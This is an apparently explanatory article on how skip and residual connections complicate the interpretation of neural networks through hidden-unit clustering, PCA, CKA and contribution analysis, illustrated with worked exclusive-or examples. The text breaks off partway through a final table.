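# Interpreting what skip connections contribute to a neural network's output

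## What a skip connection does and what a hidden-unit analysis measures

A skip connection carries a signal in a neural network past one or more layers to a later one. The transformers behind current language models have two in every block, and most deep image networks have them too. Researchers in the 1990s called them cross connections. Later authors call them shortcuts, or residual connections when the network adds the signal to the output of the layers it skipped.

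Skip connections make it harder to interpret a trained network, that is, to explain why it gives the output it does. One long-standing method is to record the activity of the network's hidden units, the ones between input and output, and search the recordings for patterns. But a skip connection can carry part of the solution around those units, or copy it into them unchanged from an earlier layer. In either case, the recordings can mislead an analyst about which part of the network computed that part of the solution.

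### Units, layers and junctions

A unit holds one number, its activation. Each connection into the unit has a weight. The unit multiplies each incoming activation by the connection's weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on examples.

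A neural network's units are arranged in layers. In a plain network, each layer receives only the activations of the layer before it, so any input information that affects the output must pass through every hidden layer. The last layer of a classifier or language model produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers of a network. The bypassed layers form the branch, and the skipped signal meets the branch's output at a point called the junction. The signal can rejoin the network there in two ways.

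The later unit may receive the skipped signal as a separate input with its own weight. With input $x$ and hidden activation $h$, the unit then computes $w_x x + w_h h + b$. Concatenation, which lays the two signals side by side before the next layer, amounts to the same thing. The alternative is addition:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the list of activations that arrives at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is the branch. The two signals now occupy the same units, and every later weight applies to their sum. (Some newer designs carry several such streams in parallel and learn how to mix them.)

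Skip connections make deep networks trainable. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced the additive, or residual, form in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) after they found that a plain 34-layer image classifier had higher training error than an 18-layer one. With skips, the 34-layer network had the lower training error, and it misclassified 25.03 per cent of the validation images, against 27.88 per cent for the 18-layer network.

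### Cascade-correlation

Much of the early work on interpreting skips concerned a single training algorithm. Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, described a procedure that builds the network while it learns:

1. The network begins with inputs wired straight to outputs and no hidden units. Training fits these direct weights until the error stops falling.
2. The algorithm creates a candidate unit that receives every input and every existing hidden unit but sends nothing onward yet. It adjusts the candidate's incoming weights so that the candidate's activation rises and falls with the error that remains.
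3. It installs the candidate as a hidden unit, freezes the incoming weights, and retrains all the weights into the outputs, including the direct ones. If the error is still too large, it returns to step 2.

The quantity that step 2 maximises is

$$S = \sum_o \Big| \sum_p (V_p - \bar V)(E_{p,o} - \bar E_o) \Big|$$

where $V_p$ is the candidate's activation on training pattern $p$, $E_{p,o}$ is the remaining error at output $o$ on that pattern, and the bars mark averages over patterns. The absolute value makes the sign irrelevant. A unit that rises with the error is as useful as one that falls with it, because the output weight can take either sign.

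Each recruited unit forms its own layer and feeds the outputs and every later recruited unit, so the finished network has skip connections between all non-adjacent layers. Step 2 also affects how to interpret the hidden units, because it adds each one for tracking the error that the existing network, including its direct weights, still makes. The hidden units therefore start out specialized in that remaining error, though retraining in step 3 can somewhat change what they and the direct weights each contribute.

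Fahlman and Lebiere's parity experiments suggest how much skip connections can contribute. The task is to report whether the number of ones among N inputs is odd. Their networks solved it for eight inputs with four or five hidden units, and Fahlman and Lebiere credited the skip connections for keeping the number of hidden units below N. An earlier study with standard training used 2N hidden units, or sixteen for eight inputs.

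### Residual blocks and the transformer

The original residual block, from 2015, computes $F(x) + x$, where $F$ is a branch of two or three layers. When $F(x)$ and $x$ differ in size, the skip connection multiplies $x$ by a matrix to make them match. The block then applies a ReLU to the sum, which sets negative entries to zero, so the skipped signal does not always pass through unchanged.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved that operation into the branch. With nothing but addition left on the skip, the recursion unrolls into a plain sum:

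$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

The state at any layer is the first state plus the outputs of all earlier branches. The network is still nonlinear because each branch computes a nonlinear function of the state it receives.

A transformer language model has the same skeleton. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, the embedding. Every block then makes two additions. In the notation of a recent survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*,

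$$x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x^l + \mathrm{attn}^l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{ffn}^l(x^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

The attention layer moves information between token positions. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final state into logits.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and each addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The skips also form a direct path from the embedding to the logits, so the current token can influence the prediction without passing through any attention or MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this path often helps with word pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack"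 followed by "Obama".

The equations above leave out normalisation, a step that rescales a vector of activations to a standard size. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean first, and a cheaper variant, RMSNorm, only rescales. Its position decides whether the skip stays clean. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compare three placements:

| Placement | One step | Skipped signal |
|---|---|---|
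| After the sum (Post-LN) | $h_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}))$ | Rescaled at every junction |
| Before the branch (Pre-LN) | $h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$ | Passes unchanged |
| On both sides of the branch (Peri-LN) | $h_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Norm}(f_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})))$ | Passes unchanged; the branch output has a controlled size |

Post-LN can erase evidence of what a branch added to the stream. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and the branch adds another (3, 4). RMSNorm divides the sum, (6, 8), by its root mean square of about 7.07, which gives about (0.85, 1.13). The result would be the same if the branch had added nothing.

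The original transformer used Post-LN. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that Pre-LN models could train without the slow warm-up phase that Post-LN needed, and modern transformers have dropped Post-LN, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). Pre-LN is now prevalent, while Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use Peri-LN. There are exceptions outside language, such as the chess network Leela, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines. Leela uses a Post-LN variant, so an intermediate state must go through a series of rescalings before it is in the form the output layer expects. Pre-LN and Peri-LN models have a milder version of this problem because they usually normalise once more before the logits.

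### Clustering and principal components

To begin a hidden-activation analysis, the analyst freezes the trained weights, runs a set of input patterns through the network, and records the activation of every hidden unit in a table with one row per pattern. Each row is a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit.

Clustering groups nearby points. Hierarchical clustering starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from each column and finds the line along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular line that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each line, called a component, accounts for a share of the total variance, and an analyst usually plots the points along the first two or three.

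Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, used both around 1990. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences made from 29 words. He then froze the weights, ran about 27,000 words through the network again, and averaged the hidden activations for each word across its occurrences. Clustering the 29 averages gave a tree that separated verbs from nouns and, among the nouns, animate things from inanimate ones, even though the input codes held no information about word class.

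In a footnote, Elman passes on Tony Plate's warning that the averaging could produce such groups even without learning, because words of one class tend to follow similar words. He recommends checking that individual occurrences cluster too.

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) used PCA to analyze hidden activations for sentences with embedded clauses and found that the activations encoded grammatical relations.

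These networks suited the method because everything that reached the output came from the hidden layer, which also received a copy of its own previous state. But the table contains no outgoing weights, so a direction with large variance may have little influence on the output.

### When the direct signal is missing, and when it is mixed in

A skip connection's effect on a hidden-unit analysis depends on how the skip joins the rest of the network. In a cross-connected network, the direct signal bypasses the hidden layer, so the analysis misses it. Shultz and Elman concluded in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* that hidden activations then give "a partial picture of the network solution at best". Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane wrote in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks* that the method suits only networks with a single hidden layer and no cross connections.

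The exclusive-or problem shows the omission in miniature. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can solve it with one hidden unit $h$ that switches on only when both inputs are 1, and with the output $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$:

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Direct signal $x_1 + x_2$ | Hidden signal $-2h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
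| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Clustering the hidden column puts the first three patterns in one group, although their outputs differ. Only the direct weights from the inputs to the output distinguish these patterns, so no clustering of the hidden unit's activations can recover the difference. This is harder to notice in larger networks. Hidden units also respond to the inputs, so their activations can form clear clusters that match the outputs even when the direct weights account for much of the difference between those outputs.

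In a residual network, the activation includes the skipped signal, which makes it difficult to separate what the layer received from what it computed. In an example with two units and four input patterns, the skipped signals are (10, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (−10, 0), and the branch adds (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The resulting activations have a variance of 100 along the first unit and 1 along the second. In PCA, the first component therefore accounts for 99 per cent of the variance but reflects only the skipped signal, and the branch's output accounts for the other 1 per cent.

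If the skip instead carries the ±1 values and the branch supplies the ±10 values, the final activations are identical, and so is every cluster and component. An analyst who also records the state before the junction can subtract it from the final activations to recover the branch output, at least where no normalisation follows the sum. But that is a different measurement from analysing the final activations alone, and the earlier state is itself a sum with the same ambiguity about what each path contributed.

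Trained networks can resemble this example. Kim and colleagues found that in trained Pre-LN transformers, large values from an attention or MLP layer persist along the skip, and the variance of the residual stream can grow exponentially with depth. Such values can dominate a PCA many layers later.

Comparing states across layers has the same problem. In the forum post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, PCA on the twelve layer states behind a single GPT-2 prediction put roughly 88 per cent of the variance on one direction. When translated into vocabulary, that direction gave the model's final prediction about 77 per cent of the time. The post treats this as weak evidence that the intermediate states already are the final prediction, which seems right. A running sum produces much of the concentration by itself. In a space with many dimensions, twelve states that each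 equal the previous one plus an independent random step of the same typical size have about 62 per cent of their variance on one direction. The difference between 62 and 88 per cent may well reflect something the model learned, but the PCA cannot show which layers contributed it.

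## How to tell when clustering or PCA has missed the direct path

In the exclusive-or network, whose output is $y = x_1 + x_2 - 2h$, the inputs 00 and 01 give the same hidden activation but different outputs. This would be impossible without skip connections, so such a pair shows that some signal bypassed the hidden layer.

Given only $h$, the best guess for this network's output is 0 when $h = 1$ and 2/3 when $h = 0$. These guesses account for one third of the output's variance. No analysis of the hidden unit's activation alone can account for the other two thirds.

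Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Suppose the network has a second hidden unit, $g = x_1 + x_2$, with an output weight of zero:

| Inputs | $g$ | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Clustering the hidden activations now gives three groups, and every pattern in a group has the same output. The direct weights contribute exactly what they did before, and $g$ adds nothing to the output. But an analyst could predict the output perfectly from the hidden layer, and would probably credit that layer with the whole solution.

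Shultz and Elman found that hidden activations were not enough to interpret cascade-correlation networks. They doubted that weights alone would be much better, since a larger network spreads its solution over many of them. In a task that resembles the exclusive-or case, they trained three networks to add two digits and report whether the sum was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. PCA on contributions, which combine activations with weights, showed that the hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". It did not have to do the addition, because the output units already sum whatever reaches them. Clustering that unit's activations would probably have revealed little beyond the equality distinction.

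### Activations without their weights

The idle unit $g$ also illustrates a fault that has nothing to do with skips, the missing outgoing weights.

Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* studied this in a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. The network had one hidden layer of 300 units and no skip connections. Each word slid through a window of 13 letter positions, and the network gave the sound of the letter in the centre. It learned to pronounce all 2,998 one-syllable training words, including irregular ones, and got 98.8 per cent of 166 made-up test words right.

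Clustering separated broad categories but misplaced individual words. When Bullinaria averaged the hidden activations for each of 65 letter-to-sound pairings, the resulting tree mostly kept vowels, consonants and silent letters apart. But a tree of 72 words containing the letter "i" paired "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. It also placed a family of words ending in "-ind" among words with a different vowel sound. Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of points, and these points hardly formed groups, since the distances between them averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

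PCA had the same trouble with the exceptions. The first three components accounted for only 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7 per cent of the variance, so a two- or three-dimensional plot left out more than three quarters of it. In a version with 30 hidden units, close to the minimum for the task, the shares rose to 17.4, 11.7 and 8.6 per cent, which Bullinaria considered only a slight improvement.

He then tried discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates groups the analyst has specified in advance. With 160 words and 300 hidden units, it separated long "i" from short "i" perfectly, but it did equally well when he assigned the words to the two groups at random. With 14,766 words and non-words, the two sounds overlapped along the best direction. Bullinaria could adjust that direction step by step until every item fell on the correct side, but the same procedure also found a direction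 that separated random groups. So in a wide layer, finding a direction that separates two groups is weak evidence that the network uses it.

His remedy was to use the directions the network had learned. For each speech sound, he multiplied the hidden activations by the weights into that sound's output unit, added the products and subtracted the unit's threshold. In a network with one hidden layer and no skips, this gives exactly the output before the final nonlinearity. "Pint" now fell on the correct side, near the border, as expected for an exception. The direction from discriminant analysis was 113 degrees away from the one defined by the output weights. In the 30-unit network the angle was 24 degrees, so spare hidden units seem to make the problem much worse.

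Using the weights fixes this fault but does not recover a direct path. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden unit's weighted signal, $-2h$, is still identical for the first three patterns. Subtracting it from the output leaves the direct signal. In Bullinaria's network, the same subtraction (before the final nonlinearity) would leave only a constant. A misplaced word like "give" and a missing direct path can look alike in a cluster tree, but what remains after the subtraction distinguishes them.

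### A small share of the variance can decide an output

PCA orders directions by variance, which is not necessarily their order of importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether the two orders match. They trained networks to compute several unrelated features of an input. Each feature determined one separate output, so all the features had equivalent roles in the task.

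The simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs. One output had to copy a single input (the easy feature), and another had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). The network got both right on every held-out example, but in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for around 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, divided entirely by the easy feature. Someone with just that plot might conclude that the network had learned only to copy one input.

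For example, suppose the easy feature moves one hidden unit by ±3 and the hard feature moves another by ±1. If the output weights are 1 and 3 respectively, each feature moves its own logit by ±3, even though the easy feature has nine times the variance in the hidden units.

Lampinen and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They took the difference between the pattern for a feature's presence and the pattern for its absence, and added multiples of it to the hidden layer. They could flip the network's answer on one feature for every test item without changing its answer on the other, unless the push along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Flipping the answer on the hard feature took a much smaller push, so the output was more sensitive to that feature's low-variance direction than to the other feature's direction.

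Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy feature first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrows the gap. Another part arises because a network can build a nonlinear function such as exclusive-or from different intermediate steps, which spreads the relevant variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and counted all the patterns relevant to it, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

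Results are mixed on how skip connections change this bias. When image networks had to report colour, texture and shape, colour dominated the final pooling layer in networks without skips. Shape dominated in residual networks, although it was still the slowest feature to learn. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the skips may interact with shape's need for information from a larger area of the image. Yet adding skips to the simple networks with binary inputs did not shift the bias, and on images with several objects the residual networks favoured colour and texture over shape, like the other networks. I would not infer how a feature reached a layer of a residual network from its share of the variance there.

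### Similarity inherited through the skip

The running sum in a residual network also affects similarity scores between layers, because a large signal carried by the skip connection can outweigh what a layer adds to it.

A common measure for such comparisons is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts it among the most widely used. To compute the linear version, the analyst runs the same examples through both layers and subtracts each unit's average activation. For each layer, the analyst then takes the dot product of every pair of examples, which gives a table of how alike the examples are in that layer. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the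 two tables when each is laid out as one long vector. With $X$ and $Y$ as the centred activations, one row per example, this works out to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating, reflecting or reordering a layer's units (orthogonal transformations) doesn't change CKA, and neither does multiplying all of them by the same nonzero number. Other invertible linear maps can change it. For example, stretching a single unit can change CKA even if the next layer's weights shrink to compensate and the network's output stays the same.

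Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure, CKA, that can change under an invertible linear map. They proved that a measure which ignores all such maps cannot tell apart layers with at least as many units as there are examples, provided that the examples' activations are linearly independent. They also argued that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random starts develop similar large components. The drawback is that CKA weights each pair of components by the variance of both, so it is biased toward large signals, as PCA is.

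The two-unit residual example shows the consequences. The skipped signal was ±10 on the first unit, and the branch added ±1 on the second. The table gives the CKA scores for the activations as recorded, and again after dividing the first unit by ten throughout:

| Comparison | As recorded | First unit divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped signal and sum | 0.99995 | 0.71 |
| Branch output and sum | 0.01 | 0.71 |
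| Skipped signal and branch output | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer reads only the second unit, the branch determines everything that follows, even though the layer seems to have done almost nothing judging by the recorded activations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the converse point that unequal scaling, duplicate units or redundant features can keep the CKA score low even when two networks match exactly in the features that matter.

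Kornblith and colleagues found this kind of pattern in a 62-layer residual network trained on small images. States after the junctions resembled one another, while activations inside the blocks did not. When the researchers plotted the similarity between every pair of layers, they saw a grid, which they attributed to the architecture.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that CKA between early and late layers was much higher in vision transformers than in residual convolutional networks. To find out why, they divided the length of the skipped vector by the length of the branch output at each junction. This ratio was also generally much higher in the transformers. A vision transformer treats each patch of an image as a token, and the models in the study had an extra class token whose final state the classifier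 used. The ratio for the class token was high in the first half of the network and low in the second, while the reverse was true for the image patches.

Raghu and colleagues took these ratios to mean that most information passes through the skips. That conclusion seems too strong, since the ratio measures only size. In the two-unit example, it is 10 regardless of which unit the next layer uses.

Their training experiment is better evidence about similarity. They trained new models without the skips in one block, and the layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the skips from a middle block reduced performance by 4 per cent. The experiment supports the view that the uniform similarity depended on the skips, but it does not measure what the skip contributed in the original network, because the rest of each model could adapt during training.

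They also used gradients to map how strongly each part of the image affected each layer's activations at the central patch, both before and after the junction. After the junction, that patch dominated the map even late in the network, but the later attention layers' own outputs, before the addition, drew on the whole image. An analyst looking only at the sum would have taken these layers to be far more local than they were. The two maps generally looked alike in the residual convolutional network, so not every network with skips has this discrepancy.

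### What activation analysis still does well

The recordings are still useful, because clustering and PCA are good at finding large, regular structure in them when the analyst does not yet know what to look for. The easy feature that dominated Lampinen and colleagues' plots did control one of the network's outputs, and Bullinaria's tree recovered real classes of sound.

CKA is also useful for matching layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a plain ten-layer image network from different random starts and asked whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA got this right 99.3 per cent of the time. The best variant of canonical correlation analysis, an older family of measures, managed 15.1 per cent. (In transformers the older measures did much better, and CKA had no consistent advantage.)

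In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA, a similarity score, and found that more than half the layers of a very deep plain network were nearly the same as the last one. They then trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The classifier results confirmed that the high similarity reflected a real defect.

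Interventions can also provide such confirmation, but they do not reveal features the first analysis missed. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with PCA, clustering or regression. Showing that one of these features affects the output does not rule out effects from other features. A strong intervention can even overwhelm the other contributions and make the chosen feature look like the only cause.

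### Checking an analysis

The first check is whether the network diagram still has a route from input to output after the measured activations are deleted. If it does, information can bypass them. In a transformer, the skip connection around each MLP layer bypasses that layer's hidden units. The full residual stream after a junction has no such bypass, because all later layers read from it. But the stream at a single token position does, since later attention layers can bring in information from other positions.

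A bypass in the diagram may carry nothing important, so the next step is to compare the clusters with the network's actual outputs, including its mistakes, rather than with the correct answers. If patterns in one cluster have different outputs, the cause may be a direct path or, as with "give", a small difference in activation that the weights amplify. When the measured layer feeds the output directly, subtracting its weighted signal will show which of the two is the cause.

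With more layers in between, the analyst can hold the measured activations at their values for one input and feed in a different input. If the output changes, a signal has bypassed the measured layer. In the exclusive-or network, holding $h$ at 0 while the input changes from 00 to 01 moves the output from 0 to 1. One such change shows that a bypass exists, but a few trials with no change do not rule one out, because the chosen inputs may send the same direct signal.

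For a residual network, the analyst should also run the same clustering, PCA or CKA on the branch output alone, recorded before the addition. Structure that appears in the sum but not in the branch output came through the skip. If structure appears only in the branch output, it is still in the sum but masked by larger signals. If both show the same clusters, the analyst should check the skipped signal too, because the branch may have copied a distinction that was already there.

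Finally, it helps to repeat the analysis with shuffled labels and on an untrained copy of the network. Bullinaria's random groups show why the shuffled labels matter. The untrained copy guards against assuming that training put a feature in the layer where it was found. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

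## Computing contributions from weights and activations

Contribution analysis measures each connection separately, as the sender's activation times the connecting weight. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.8 and an output weight of −2 contributes −1.6. Subtracting a layer's weighted signal from the output, or holding the layer fixed while the input changes, can show that a direct path matters, but not which connections carry the direct signal or what each one does.

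An output unit adds up whatever reaches it, so an input's contribution and a hidden unit's contribution are amounts of the same thing, and the analyst can compare them directly. (Attribution graphs, which trace influence between features in language models, use a similar product.)

### From one hidden layer to every sender

Sanger introduced the method in *Contribution Analysis* (1989) for networks with a single hidden layer. According to Shultz and Elman, he thought contributions would be more informative than weights or activations alone. A connection has little effect if either its weight or the sending unit's activation is small, even if the other is large.

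Sanger multiplied the weight and activation by a third factor, the sign of the correct answer (the target), so that a positive contribution meant the hidden unit pushed the output toward the target. He computed this for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern in a small network that turned written English into speech sounds, then ran PCA on two-dimensional slices of the resulting three-dimensional array. A slice for one output unit showed how the hidden units together produced that output, and a slice for one hidden unit showed how it affected the different outputs.

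Shultz and Elman extended this to cascade-correlation networks by counting every unit with a connection to an output as a sender, including the inputs. Their contribution is

$$c_{ijk} = w_{jk}\,a_{ij}\,2t_{ki}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the activation of sender $j$ on input pattern $i$, $w_{jk}$ is its weight into output $k$, and $t_{ki}$ is that output's target. The targets were +0.5 and −0.5, so doubling them gives +1 or −1. For targets of 1 and 0, the equivalent factor is $2t-1$.

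They also replaced Sanger's slices with a single table that has one row per input pattern and one column per output weight. A network with four inputs, eight hidden units and two outputs has 24 such columns, plus two for the biases if the analyst includes them. The skip connections from the inputs have their own columns, and one analysis covers the whole network.

The full procedure is as follows:

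1. Record activations as for a hidden-activation analysis, but for every unit that connects to an output, including the inputs.
2. Multiply each activation by its weight into each output to fill the table. The analyst may also multiply by the sign of the target, as Sanger did.
3. Compute the correlation or the covariance between every pair of columns, and run PCA on the result.
4. Decide how many components to keep. The scree test plots the variance of each component from largest to smallest and keeps those that come before the curve levels off.
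5. Rotate the components that remain. Shultz and Elman used varimax, which turns the axes so that each component depends strongly on a few columns and weakly on the others. This usually makes the components easier to interpret.
6. Plot the component scores, which give each input pattern's position on each component, to find out what a component distinguishes.
7. Examine the loadings, which give the strength of the association between each column and each component, to find out which connections make that distinction.

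Steps 2 and 3 each contain a choice, and both choices can change the result considerably.

### Whether to include the target's sign

In the exclusive-or network, with output $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$, the contributions for the input 11 are 1, 1 and −2. The correct answer is 0, so the target's sign is negative and the scaled contributions are −1, −1 and +2. The inputs push the output toward the wrong answer, and the hidden unit cancels their effect. Unscaled contributions show this only if the analyst looks up the correct answer, which Shultz and Elman considered a disadvantage of leaving out the sign.

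However, a network has no access to the target when it computes an output. In this example, $x_1$ sends the same signal of 1 for the inputs 10 and 11, but scaling turns it into 1 for one input and −1 for the other. Shultz and Elman raised this objection to their own method.

More seriously, scaling puts the correct answers into the data. For example, the bias contributes the same amount on every pattern, so it cannot distinguish between patterns. After scaling, however, its column equals the bias weight times the sign of the correct answer, which separates the two answers perfectly. This would also happen in an untrained network, as long as its bias weight was not zero.

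The scaling may have affected some of Shultz and Elman's results. When they trained networks on a multiplication version of the digit-comparison task, the main component separated "greater than" from "less than", and its loadings included the bias unit's contributions, which could have varied only because of the scaling. Inputs that are never negative, such as the digits in this task, have a milder form of the problem, because the target alone determines the sign of their scaled contributions.

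In the two-spirals problem, scaling had the opposite effect and hid the answer. The network receives the coordinates of a point and must report which of two interlocking spirals it lies on. Each point $(x, y)$ on one spiral has a partner $(-x, -y)$ on the other. The direct contributions of the two points are equal and opposite, and their targets also have opposite signs, so scaling makes the contributions identical. Shultz and Elman found that their PCA gave partners the same scores, and concluded that scaling seemed to obscure part of the solution.

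Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, then dropped the target's sign and reported more interesting insights from the same kind of analysis. Leaving the sign out seems the better default for describing what a network computes. An analyst who wants to see which contributions helped on a particular pattern can still apply the sign after PCA, so that the PCA input doesn't include it.

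Bullinaria's variant multiplies by the sign of the total signal reaching the output unit, including its threshold, instead of using the target. It agrees with Sanger's version whenever the network is right. When the network is wrong, Bullinaria's positive contributions are those that pushed toward the mistaken answer, which makes them more useful for explaining the mistake.

### Whether to use correlations or covariances

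PCA can use either the covariances or the correlations between columns. With covariances, a connection whose contribution varies more has more influence on the components. Using correlations prevents this by dividing each column by its standard deviation, which puts all columns on the same scale.

Shultz and colleagues argued for covariances because standardising removes the differences between weights. The algebra makes their case even stronger. The standard deviation of an unscaled contribution $wa$ is the size of $w$ times the standard deviation of $a$, so dividing by it cancels the weight and leaves only its sign:

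$$\mathrm{corr}(w_1a_1,\,w_2a_2) = \pm\,\mathrm{corr}(a_1,\,a_2)$$

Reversing the sign of a column does not change the variance of any component or the scores of the patterns. So for a network with one output, PCA on the correlations gives the same plot as a standardised PCA of the activations. Including the inputs among the senders still helps the analyst, but the analysis loses the weights, which were the reason for computing contributions.

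If the unit $g = x_1 + x_2$ from the earlier exclusive-or example had an output weight of 0.001 instead of zero, its contribution would never exceed 0.002. That contribution would count as much as the hidden unit's −2 in a correlation analysis but would be negligible in a covariance analysis.

### Results on three problems

Shultz and colleagues compared the options on three problems, partly with networks from the earlier studies. They trained three networks on each problem and described the results as similar across the three. The percentages below come from one network per problem.

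| Problem | Scaled, correlations | Unscaled, correlations | Unscaled, covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous exclusive-or | Four clusters, but no clear role for each component | Components 1 and 2 follow the inputs; component 3 separates the answers | Component 1 separates the answers (44.3%); 2 and 3 follow the inputs (26.1% and 25.6%) |
| Arithmetic comparison | Three components jointly separate answers and operations | The largest components follow the inputs; smaller ones partly separate answers and operations | Component 1 orders the answers (51.1%); 2 separates the operations (20.2%) |
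| Two spirals | Symmetry, but no separation | Symmetry, but no separation | Components 2 and 4 together (20.7% and 9.8%) separate most points |

The continuous exclusive-or problem replaces the four patterns with 100 points on a grid. The answer is positive when one coordinate is high and the other is low. The networks recruited five or six hidden units and classified every training point correctly. When the analysis used covariances, three components accounted for 96.0 per cent of the variance. The largest component separated positive answers from negative ones and loaded mainly on the second, third and fourth hidden units. The other two tracked the two coordinates, although the network was not trained to output them.

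The arithmetic comparison mixed addition and multiplication problems. The largest component ran from "greater than" to "less than", with "equal to" in the middle, at least for addition. The next component separated multiplication from addition and loaded strongly on the input that specified the operation. Two smaller components, with 10.6 and 7.0 per cent of the variance, tracked the two digits. On one of them, the 20 patterns with the most extreme scores had an average first digit of 8.25 at one end and 0.55 at the other.

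By contrast, no component of the unscaled correlation analysis isolated the "equal to" problems. The scaled correlation analysis separated the answers and operations but did not represent the digits.

The two-spirals problem had 194 points, and the networks needed 12 to 16 hidden units. Six components accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variance in contributions. When Shultz and colleagues plotted the second component against the fourth, a diagonal line separated the spirals except for 11 points on each. None of their correlation analyses, with or without scaling, had separated the spirals.

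These comparisons favour covariances, but three networks per problem is a small sample, and Shultz and colleagues judged each analysis mainly by how clearly it showed distinctions they already knew about. They do not report a covariance analysis of scaled contributions, so it is unclear whether covariances would have fixed Sanger's version.

PCA separated the spirals less accurately than adding up each row of the contribution table, plus the bias, would have. That sum is the network's output before its final nonlinearity, and it would have separated the spirals perfectly because the network had learned all 194 points. The largest principal component, with 40.7 per cent of the variance, mainly tracked the $x$ coordinate.

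### Opposing contributions in the four-pattern network

The original exclusive-or network is small enough to show how this happens. Shultz and Elman thought four patterns were too few to make the analysis worthwhile, but with so few, every number is easy to check. The contributions are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-2h$:

| Inputs | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $-2h$ | Sum (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
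| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Averaging over the four patterns, the covariance matrix of the three contributions is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 & -0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & -0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variances along its three principal components (the eigenvalues of the matrix) are about 0.93, 0.25 and 0.07. The next table gives the scores before any rotation, along with each component's share of the variance in the contributions and in the output:

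| Component | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Share of contribution variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | −0.77 | −0.44 | −0.44 | 1.66 | 75% | 21% |
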